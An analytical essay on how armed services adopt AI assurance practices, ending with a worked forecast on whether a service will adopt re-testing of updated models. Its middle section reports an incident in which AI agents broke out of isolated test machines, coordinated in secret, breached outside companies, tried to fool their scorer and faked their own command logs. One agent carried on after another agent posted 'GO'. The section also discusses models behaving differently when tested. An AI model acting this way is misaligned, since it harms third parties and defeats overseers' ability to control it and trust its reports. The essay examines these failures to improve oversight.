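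Another part of the Senate bill might do more for assurance than the command would. The Senate Armed Services Committee would write the review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central place to report incidents. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not then waive that process. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, favours such legislation. He told a conference in June that 36 years in uniform had given him the instinct to say "leave us alone we know how to do this", but that he now saw why policy alone was not enough.

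### Britain's rule on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. As a joint service publication, it binds the ministry and all three services. It covers AI from planning through testing to use, and requires teams to assess ethical and safety risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. Each major defence organisation, including each service, must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure compliance.

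The United States has no single equivalent to JSP 936, which a British programme manager can use as a starting point. An American manager has to piece together her duties from the ethical principles, Directive 3000.09, the DOT&E manual, the software instruction and her own service's rules. Avant would expect the British manager to take JSP 936 seriously, because he has no separate legislature to appeal to.

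There is little public evidence on whether the British services have changed what they do. In May 2025, a few months after placing the contracts, the British Army took Asgard, a targeting system that uses AI, to an exercise in Estonia. Ministers praised its speed. It isn't clear from the public record which tests Asgard had to pass under JSP 936, or whether anyone could have stopped the army from taking it. The senior officers responsible for AI belong to the organisations that want the systems, so they lack the independence of SUBSAFE's engineers. Britain's Military Aviation Authority is more independent, but its power covers only aviation.

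British services have trusted officers over technical controls before, as with nuclear locks. Kier's theory would therefore predict that they will fill in the forms for JSP 936 but rely on a commander's judgment when a test result is awkward. Published refusals to approve AI systems would be good evidence against that prediction.

### The five levels and the two theories

The codings below apply the five levels to assurance, so a large programme for using AI may still score low.

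| Practice | Level | Why it is not higher |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force doctrine note on AI | 1 | Discusses failure but gives units no procedure |
| Benchmarks and monitoring under the software instruction | 2 | Each service decides what is good enough |
| Service test agencies | 3 | They report; others decide |
| Authority to operate | 3, with real refusals | Officials check security more than accuracy |
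| AI career fields and integration leads | 1 for assurance, 3 for using AI | Nobody is known to have advanced by stopping a system |
| X-62A flight tests | 3, with test-pilot careers typical of 5 | A research programme, not a rule for fielded systems |
| Common evaluation system | Beginning of 3 | A request to industry, with no power to refuse |
| Robotic systems command as tester | None yet | Not law; would reach 3 if funded |
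| JSP 936 | 2, with some posts at 3 | Little public evidence of use or refusal |

Rosen's theory fits the services' work on robots much better than their work on assurance. For robots, the services have career fields, proposed promotion tracks and a vision of a war in which the side that adapts fastest wins. Even for robots, though, most of the public pressure has come from civilians. Hegseth announced the command, and a civilian secretary signed the Army's order. Congress put similar pressure behind naval aviation in 1926, but Moffett and Reeves were already working on aviation inside the Navy.

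AI assurance has no advocate with Moffett's influence over promotions. Its advocates are more like Courtney, who proposes tiered assurance certificates that every service would accept. He is a lieutenant and an engineering duty officer, a specialist who does not go on to command warships. His proposal may be right, but he can't promise promotion to officers who adopt it.

Culture better explains why the strictest testing is in aviation. Pilots were used to test flights, limits and clearances long before AI arrived, and the X-62A's software had to fit those practices. But the pilots were also protecting themselves, as submariners were under SUBSAFE, and it is hard to separate culture from self-protection while a pilot is on board. Autonomous drones carry no crew, so if the Air Force tests their software as strictly as it tested the X-62A's, its habits matter more than its fear of losing crews.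 The Predator's early history suggests that the fear matters more.

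## Whether misalignment can be adopted by the same routes as unreliability

The services' testers mostly look for unreliability, such as a model failing to find a truck or a dogfighting program flying too close to the other aircraft. A misaligned system could pass many of these tests, because it can do its job well and still do things that nobody authorised. Before 2026 an officer could reasonably leave this worry to researchers, since the best-known military example was Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, but in July 2026 a real case occurred at a company that supplies the Pentagon.

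### What OpenAI's agents did

To test how well its models could attack software, OpenAI gave a set of hacking exercises to AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own by running commands and reading the results. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, on a virtual computer cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, without being told to, found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

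Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for joining, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents also practised faking the record of their own commands. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes, though all those the investigators saw were easy to spot, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agreement with OpenAI kept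 the investigators from assessing its safeguards, and they did not check the company's own report.

OpenAI calls this behaviour misaligned, and the word fits, but it came from persistence rather than rebellion. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents kept going when they should have stopped, and they gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

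OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, this happened in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed.

### How the two kinds of failure differ

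An analyst can learn that a program misses trucks if someone counts the trucks. But a misaligned agent may give her the answer she asked for, and she would have to read a log of its actions to learn that it broke into another unit's files to get it. Even specialists can overlook such behaviour. An internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Anthropic says that two of the three organisations its models entered had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Change from the field depends on soldiers dropping tools that visibly fail, so it will do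 little about failures that go unnoticed.

When an AI agent misbehaves, finding out what happened may be easier than after an ordinary accident. The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, which nobody has for a pilot after a crash. Finding out why it happened is harder. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that reinforced it, which could take weeks or months. The vendor holds the evidence needed to do this. The Navy owned the shipyard that had overhauled the *Thresher*, so after she sank it could question anyone there. A service whose AI agent misbehaved would have only the access its contract gave it. Without the vendor's records, an inquiry could easily blame the operator, and the shock would then lead to more operator training instead of better tests.

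The July breach harmed companies but injured nobody. The first serious military case may well be similar, with an agent getting into a contractor's or an ally's network. Services act mainly on visible losses of their own people, so they might treat such a breach as an embarrassment. Politicians might take it more seriously, because a minister would have to explain it to the ally. Coded locks on nuclear weapons similarly came about through civilians, who feared unauthorised use more than officers did.

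Ordinary testing is also less likely to reveal misalignment. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The six runs belong to only three incidents, so the true rate could be quite different. Doing 70,000 runs on a computer is far cheaper than dropping 70,000 bombs, but no team can read that many transcripts, so testers would need another program to pick out the suspicious ones.

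The result also depends on the setting. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs without this protection and 0.1 per cent with it. A hundred test runs of the protected version would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour. If the service then connected the model to its own planning software without the protection, the agent would misbehave in about 10 per cent of runs, even after a clean test.

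A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Until 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test ran. Researchers found the discrepancy only by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. OpenAI's agents frequently reasoned about how the scorer would judge them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during a test that it seemed to be in one. As with the cars, the remedy is to watch the system in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory.

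| Property | Unreliability | Misalignment | Effect on the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Crashes and false alarms are obvious, missed targets are not | The result may be right and only the method wrong | Blocks change from the field |
| Attribution | Usually to a part, a software version or a condition | Logs can show what happened, but the cause may lie in the vendor's training | Weakens the effect of a shock |
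| Who is harmed | Often the service's own people | Outside companies in the first cases | Weakens self-protection, may prompt civilian intervention |
| Ordinary testing | Usually reveals it if conditions are realistic | Often misses it | Makes certificates less useful and gives testers little to show a promotion board |

Unreliability has the advantage in all four rows, though not always by much, since the Patriot's misclassifications were rare too.

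### Obedience as a way in

One reason to expect armed services to take up misalignment is that they already care about obedience. A soldier who shoots badly gets more practice, while one who leaves his post without permission may face a court martial. An AI system that pursues aims of its own is more like the second soldier. Farrell and Terriff's work suggests that a service chief can change a culture by tying a new practice to an existing loyalty, and obedience to lawful orders is one of the oldest military loyalties.

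The White House's June 2026 memorandum already describes misalignment in terms an officer could use, without using the word. It defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". A system that lacks steerability is pursuing other objectives, which is what misalignment means. Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary, which a commander needs when steering has failed. OpenAI's agents were poorly steered during exercises in July, and OpenAI had poor control of them because it was not running its usual monitors. OpenAI believes those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

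In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum in still more military terms, as requiring AI that is "steerable to the commander's intent" and controllable when it drifts. Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, finds more continuity than change from Biden's policy. If he is right, leaders of both parties want roughly this kind of AI, and a service that worked on it would have less reason to expect the next president to reverse the policy.

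Some of the rules that services teach recruits would also apply to software. An American sailor or Marine on guard duty learns to leave his post only when properly relieved and to take orders only from certain people, such as the commanding officer and the officers of the guard. One of OpenAI's agents broke a rule of this kind. It had paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A sergeant would recognise the fault. A manual could tell units to check that an agent ignores instructions from anyone outside its chain of command. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) make the related proposal that doctrine should set out where and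 how AI informs command decisions.

Pride should be less of an obstacle than it was when the Royal Navy objected to coded locks on nuclear weapons, because putting a lock on a program doesn't call anyone's honour into question.

But obedience only partly captures the problem, because the agents in July were in a sense too devoted to their task. Services admire people who refuse to give up, so an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds will look like a good soldier in a demonstration. Officers also learn that a mission has limits, including rules of engagement and boundaries between units, so they already have the concepts to understand the problem, but someone would still have to teach them to see an agent's persistence as a possible warning.

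### Vendors, retraining and politics

The memorandum calls for the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour, but for most models the services use, only the vendor can do much of that. Nguyen observes that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. A service can write instructions for a model, limit what it can access and switch it off, so it has more influence over controllability than over steerability. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on both, if Congress funds it.

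Its definition of an AI incident also fits misalignment poorly. "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, with malfunctions and enemy attacks as examples. The July agents leaked data, so that case would probably count. But the definition might not cover an agent that did its job well while quietly giving itself access to a network it should not have been on.

Retraining is an even bigger problem for misalignment than for unreliability. OpenAI found that agents communicated without authorisation and probed the systems around them more often as a single training run progressed. Two versions of one model, perhaps only weeks apart, could therefore score about the same at finding trucks but differ in the behaviour a commander most needs to know about, and approval that takes months would come too late.

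The Pentagon may also have a narrower idea of obedience, in which a model refuses fewer requests. Released documents suggest that it asked OpenAI for such a system, according to *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026). A commander has good reason to want this, since an engineer clearing mines needs a model that will answer lawful questions about explosives. But some of OpenAI's agents read the message board in July, judged the activity unethical and declined to join in. It is unclear whether training a model to refuse its users less often would also make it less likely to decline in a case like that, and a service would want to find out before ordering such a model.

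Politics makes misalignment harder to discuss. When Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use, President Trump called it a "radical Left AI company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that several of the 2026 bills to restrict military AI came from Democrats, including Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand. American officers try to stay out of party politics, so an officer who warned about misaligned models might worry about appearing partisan.

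Her concern would differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted to restrict what the armed forces could do with a working model, while misalignment concerns whether the model does what the armed forces want. OpenAI's deal suggests the Pentagon can tell the two apart. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but kept the right to build technical safeguards into its systems, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the department had also wanted safeguards to make the models behave as they should. An officer would probably get a better hearing if she talked about control of the system and left out company policy.

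### After the breach

OpenAI paused some training and required monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A service could copy this rule for an agent that drafts supply plans, but it would work poorly for air defence during a raid, where half an hour is too long to leave a dangerous system running and a pause may be as dangerous as the fault.

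No service appears to have announced a change in its testing, training or rules because of the breach. A service may have made changes without announcing them, especially on classified networks. The department's instruction on AI-generated code took effect on 8 September, but it came from the ministry rather than a service, deals with a different problem and was probably being prepared well before July.

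On 31 August, five days after OpenAI published its report, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both had cleared the security level for sensitive unclassified data. ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The decision was defensible, because the military version of ChatGPT is for paperwork and planning, and an unreleased research model working under reduced safeguards had done most of the damage in July. But the clearance certifies only that the system can hold sensitive data and doesn't cover how an agent behaves when it gets stuck.

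### Senate bill S. 4656

Congress has come closer than the services to naming the problem. On 2 June 2026, a month before the breach, Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would require companies that supply the most advanced models to report "materially concerning model behavior" to the Pentagon within seven days, including deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". The limit would be 72 hours if a model tried to copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The duty would cover any model the company has developed, including an internal research model like the one at OpenAI.

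The bill would also restrict how the Pentagon fields AI for "high-consequence" uses, such as support for lethal targeting. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system realistically, recorded how it can fail, and given operators a way to switch it off. The conditions also include continuous monitoring and suitable training and doctrine. A service that valued the system more than the manual would then have a reason to write the manual first, which could move the service to the fourth level of adoption. Other parts of the bill would ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress approved them individually, which made the bill much harder to pass.

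The reporting rule would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after tracing it to its agents. It might have helped in late May, when the internal team first saw an agent reach the internet. But the seven-day reporting period starts only when a company discovers something that official guidance lists or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. OpenAI's leaders had not understood the early signs, so whether the rule applied would have depended largely on the examples in the guidance. Reports would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The defence secretary would then pass them to several offices, including the CDAO's and Cyber Command, but the services would receive them only if he added them as recipients.

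The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee, which chose other language for its defence bill eight days later. That language mostly follows a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The defence bill's central incident record would include "unintended behavior" and near misses, so a misaligned agent that did no harm could still appear there. DOT&E would have to ensure the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's latest request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

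On 29 September, Gillibrand introduced another bill, S. 5601, with Senator Jim Banks, a Republican. It drops the earlier bill's limits on weapons but keeps its reporting requirements. The bill would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that have spent heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that has (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). These companies would have to report past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Like the earlier bill, S. 5601 went to the Armed Services Committee, and in October it was still a proposal.

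The new bill is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and Banks presents it as protection against adversaries who steal American technology. Treating misalignment as an insider threat may be the easiest way to get a service to address it. The services have had insider-threat offices since the leaks of classified documents in the early 2010s, with staff, forms and a duty to report, and an agent that uses its access for something nobody authorised looks much like an insider threat. But those offices vet people and control access to files. They would need engineers to tell them whether an agent that had faked its records was likely to do it again.

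## Working through a forecast for one assurance practice

A service would need engineers of the same kind to re-test a targeting model each time the vendor changes it. This practice suits a forecast because it is narrow enough for an outsider to check. As of early December 2026, how likely is it that at least one of the five American services will have such re-testing in written doctrine and training by the end of 2028?

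### Defining the event

The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed testing a forecasting question by whether a clairvoyant could answer it without having to ask what any of the words mean. "The Army takes re-testing seriously" fails that test. The following version comes closer to passing.

By 31 December 2028, a service tells units, in an official publication that is in force, not to use an updated AI model to support targeting until it has passed a new test run or checked by someone other than the vendor. The service also teaches the rule in a course or grades units on it in an exercise. An update is any change to the model, its instructions or the software around it. Supporting targeting means finding, identifying or ranking targets, or recommending weapons. An automated test that takes an hour counts, and so does a rule that lets a commander waive the test in an emergency.

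The publication and a syllabus or exercise report would settle the question, as would a finding by GAO or DOT&E. If nothing has become public by June 2029, the answer is no. This rule would wrongly count a classified manual as a failure, but without it the question might never be resolved.

Several likely developments would come close but would not count. The software instruction requires teams to record model versions, but it is a departmental rule about software development. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, comes closer. Its section 1513 would require the department to write policy on AI used for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", including procedures for fielding a system after material changes to its models or data. That would still be departmental policy, one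 level below the fourth level of adoption, even if the services had paid for the testers.

### Starting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. His team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that around 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years. He and Amos Tversky used the term "inside view" for reasoning from the details of one's own project, and "outside view" for reasoning from the record of similar projects.

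Forecasters can quickly learn to use the outside view. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a tutorial of less than an hour that taught people to look for comparable cases, among other habits. It improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in tournaments run for American intelligence agencies.

Of the eight safety cases coded earlier, Naval Reactors had written procedures and trained crews within about two years of the first serious push, and SUBSAFE arguably did too. That is one or two cases out of eight, or 12 to 25 per cent. This figure is probably too high because the cases are famous, but a page in a targeting manual is a much smaller request than SUBSAFE.

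### Four routes

The inputs below are illustrative first guesses. An order that civilians issue because of an accident counts only under accidents, to avoid double counting.

| Route | Chance that it starts | Chance that it then succeeds in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian order | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Senior officers and careers | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Accident | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Demand from the field | 25% | 20% | 5% |

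A civilian order is the easiest route to start. The new Directive 3000.09 ordered by the president, the defence bills in Congress and the assessment standards due in June 2027 could each include re-testing after updates. But an order might come too late or miss the models that matter. If the House draft became law in January 2027, the department would have until January 2028 to write its policy, leaving the services less than a year to produce manuals and courses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the existing law requires assessments only of "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting model used by 200 analysts could go unassessed.

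The second route needs a respected officer to take up the cause, and none has visibly done so yet. If a service chief did, the odds of adoption would be fairly good, because a chief can order a manual. General Gray issued *Warfighting* within two years of becoming commandant. Changes to officers' careers would have little effect by 2028, because they take decades to work.

The accident route starts if an inquiry publicly links an AI model to a strike on the wrong target or to the deaths of friendly troops. New models are arriving quickly, so even odds of this happening within two years seem reasonable. Six of the ten officials GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, KJZZ reported. The inquiry would also have to blame an untested update, and a service would have to respond with a manual, not just a repair.

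Units could also demand re-testing after an update makes a familiar program worse. Some probably will, but their experience has to reach the people who write manuals. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to American training and doctrine, so an estimate of a 20 per cent chance of success within two years may be too high.

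### Combining them

Adding the four results gives 39.5 per cent, which is too high because it counts futures in which two routes succeed twice. The usual method is to work out the chance that every route fails and subtract it from one. If the routes are independent:

1 − (0.88 × 0.95 × 0.825 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.655, or about 34 per cent.

The four routes aren't independent. An accident would alarm politicians, give a reforming officer an audience and make units more suspicious of updates. All four are also limited by the need for testers, realistic data and enough computing to repeat a test within days. Without these, a sensible headquarters would not publish a re-testing rule, because its units would have to break it every month.

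Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one service will be able to re-test that quickly in time, and that every route fails if none can. For each route to keep the overall chance in the table, its chance when a service does have the means must double, to 24, 10, 35 and 10 per cent. The sum for that future is:

1 − (0.76 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.90), or about 60 per cent.

Since that future has a 50 per cent chance, the forecast is 30 per cent. It has fallen from 34 per cent because the routes now tend to succeed in the same futures. These four figures give a forecast between 17.5 and 39.5 per cent no matter how the routes overlap, so the estimates for the routes deserve more scrutiny than the exact link between them.

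### Which input matters most

Accidents contribute most to the first sum. Removing that route lowers the total from 34 per cent to 21. Removing civilian orders instead lowers it to 26, and removing either one of the other two routes lowers it to 31.

The weakest number in the table is the 35 per cent chance that an accident leads to a manual in time. An accident is as likely to happen late in the period as early, so a service would have about a year to respond on average. SUBSAFE's full manual took 11 years, and Patriot crew training changed little even after the shootdowns of 2003. Ten per cent is more realistic, and it changes the result of the sum that allows for shared means to about 22 per cent.

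That is within the range from the historical cases, and it is a better forecast than 34. The higher figure is also suspect because breaking an event into routes tends to make it look more likely, as each route brings a story to mind. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent.

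The opposite mistake is to leave out a route. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by far less than the probability of the missing causes. In this forecast, a service might adopt the test without any of the four pushes because a vendor has built a convenient version into its product. Adding 3 per cent for all other routes would raise the first sum to only 36 per cent, so the omission is probably not serious.

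The revised forecast depends most on whether a service will have the means to re-test quickly. If the chance of that were 80 per cent instead of 50, the forecast would rise from 22 per cent to 36, and at 20 per cent it would fall to 9. If it were certain that civilians would order re-testing, the forecast would rise only to 28 per cent. A contract for the common test harness that the Defense Innovation Unit asked for, followed by a working version, would therefore raise the forecast more than another memorandum would.

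### The same sum for misalignment

A comparable practice would be to re-test AI agents for unauthorised actions after every update, before they get access to an operational network. The test might give an agent a task it can't complete and check whether it breaks into a system it isn't authorised to access. The deadline and standard of evidence are the same, and the inputs are again illustrative.

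| Route | Chance that it starts | Chance that it then succeeds in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian order | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Senior officers and careers | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Accident | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Demand from the field | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

If the routes are independent, the total probability is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.995), or about 11 per cent. This is roughly a third of the comparable figure for targeting models. Reducing the 11 per cent by the same proportion as the first forecast was reduced gives about 7 per cent.

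Demand from the field nearly disappears because the failures are hard to see, and accidents are less likely to lead to adoption because the victims are likely to be outsiders. Testers also have less to put in a manual, because they know how to count missed trucks but have no agreed way to measure how often an agent will exceed its orders.

The civilian route is weaker partly because politicians are focusing on companies. According to Vincent, the bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would have large contractors certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate. It would also produce voluntary guidance for contractors. Companies could comply with all of this without any service teaching its units about misaligned agents.

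The 7 per cent figure is also less certain than the 22 per cent figure. No service has adopted a practice like this before, and one serious breach of a military network could make most of these inputs obsolete.

### Events that should change the estimate

In a study of forecasting tournaments, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that people who revised their estimates often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made occasional large changes. The table lists the main occasions for revising the forecast on targeting models.

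| Date | Event | What would raise the estimate | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 or early 2027 | Final defence act for fiscal 2027 | Binding rules on re-testing, with money for testers | No such rules, or no new budget |
| From January 2027 | Hearings in the new Congress | Questions to service chiefs about specific updates | Hearings that leave testing out |
| 31 January 2027 | Report on advanced AI | Deadlines for each service | General principles, or no report |
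| 1 June 2027 | Standards for assessing AI models | A new assessment after each update | One assessment per system, or a long delay |
| October 2027 | Target date for the Autonomous Warfare Command | Testers who don't answer to the people fielding the systems | Pressure to field first and test later |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of major systems due | A service withdraws a system that did badly | Poor results with no consequences |
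| Any time | New Directive 3000.09 | Re-testing extended to AI that recommends targets | Wider scope for waivers |

The defence act is the hardest to predict. In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the Pentagon's spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that Congress will instead extend the old budget for a whole year. The Pentagon normally can't start new programmes under such an extension, so an extension would hurt the test capacity the forecast depends on.

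The midterm elections should raise the estimate slightly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate the government's dealings with AI companies, but they have also promised inquiries into chips, data centres, surveillance and much else. Hearings on contracts could take up a year without covering whether brigades re-test their software.

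The January report deserves little weight until people can read it. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee writing it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before finishing it. They warn that it could become "a box-checking exercise".

An accident's effect on the forecast would depend on when it happened and who died. On average, it would raise the forecast from 22 per cent to about 25. An accident that killed a service's own pilots early in 2027 should raise it much more. One in October 2028 would hardly matter, because no service could write and teach a new rule in time.

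A service that was going to meet the deadline would normally have a draft manual or a pilot course by the summer of 2028. If neither existed by then, a forecaster could reasonably lower the estimate from 22 per cent to 5.

### Common errors

1. Counting paper as practice. One of the first parts of the Responsible AI plan that the services and agencies completed was to name or hire people to lead it, according to GAO. That was a sensible start, but a list of names doesn't test anything. If a forecaster treated every civilian order as a success, that route would rise from 12 per cent to 60, and the first sum from 34 per cent to 70.

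2. Choosing only successful precedents. Someone who knew only about SUBSAFE might give an accident a 90 per cent chance of producing a manual. The first sum would then come to 56 per cent. The remedy is to list the comparison cases before looking up how they ended, and to include some that few people remember.

3. Counting one cause under two routes. Suppose that half of the 12 per cent for civilian orders came from imagining a minister's reaction to an accident. Those futures are already in the accident estimate. Removing them lowers the first sum to 30 per cent.

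4. Fitting a theory after the event. Before President Nixon went to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to things they believed had happened. Scholars can do the same with theories. If a service adopts re-testing in 2028, a follower of Posen will find a worried senator and a follower of Rosen will find an ambitious general. Each should write down now what the records ought to show, and in what order.

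The outcome in 2028 will not show whether 22 per cent was a good estimate, because events with that probability happen more than one time in five. A forecaster can test her judgment by making separate estimates for each service and for a dozen other practices, then checking whether about a fifth of the things she rated at 20 per cent came true.
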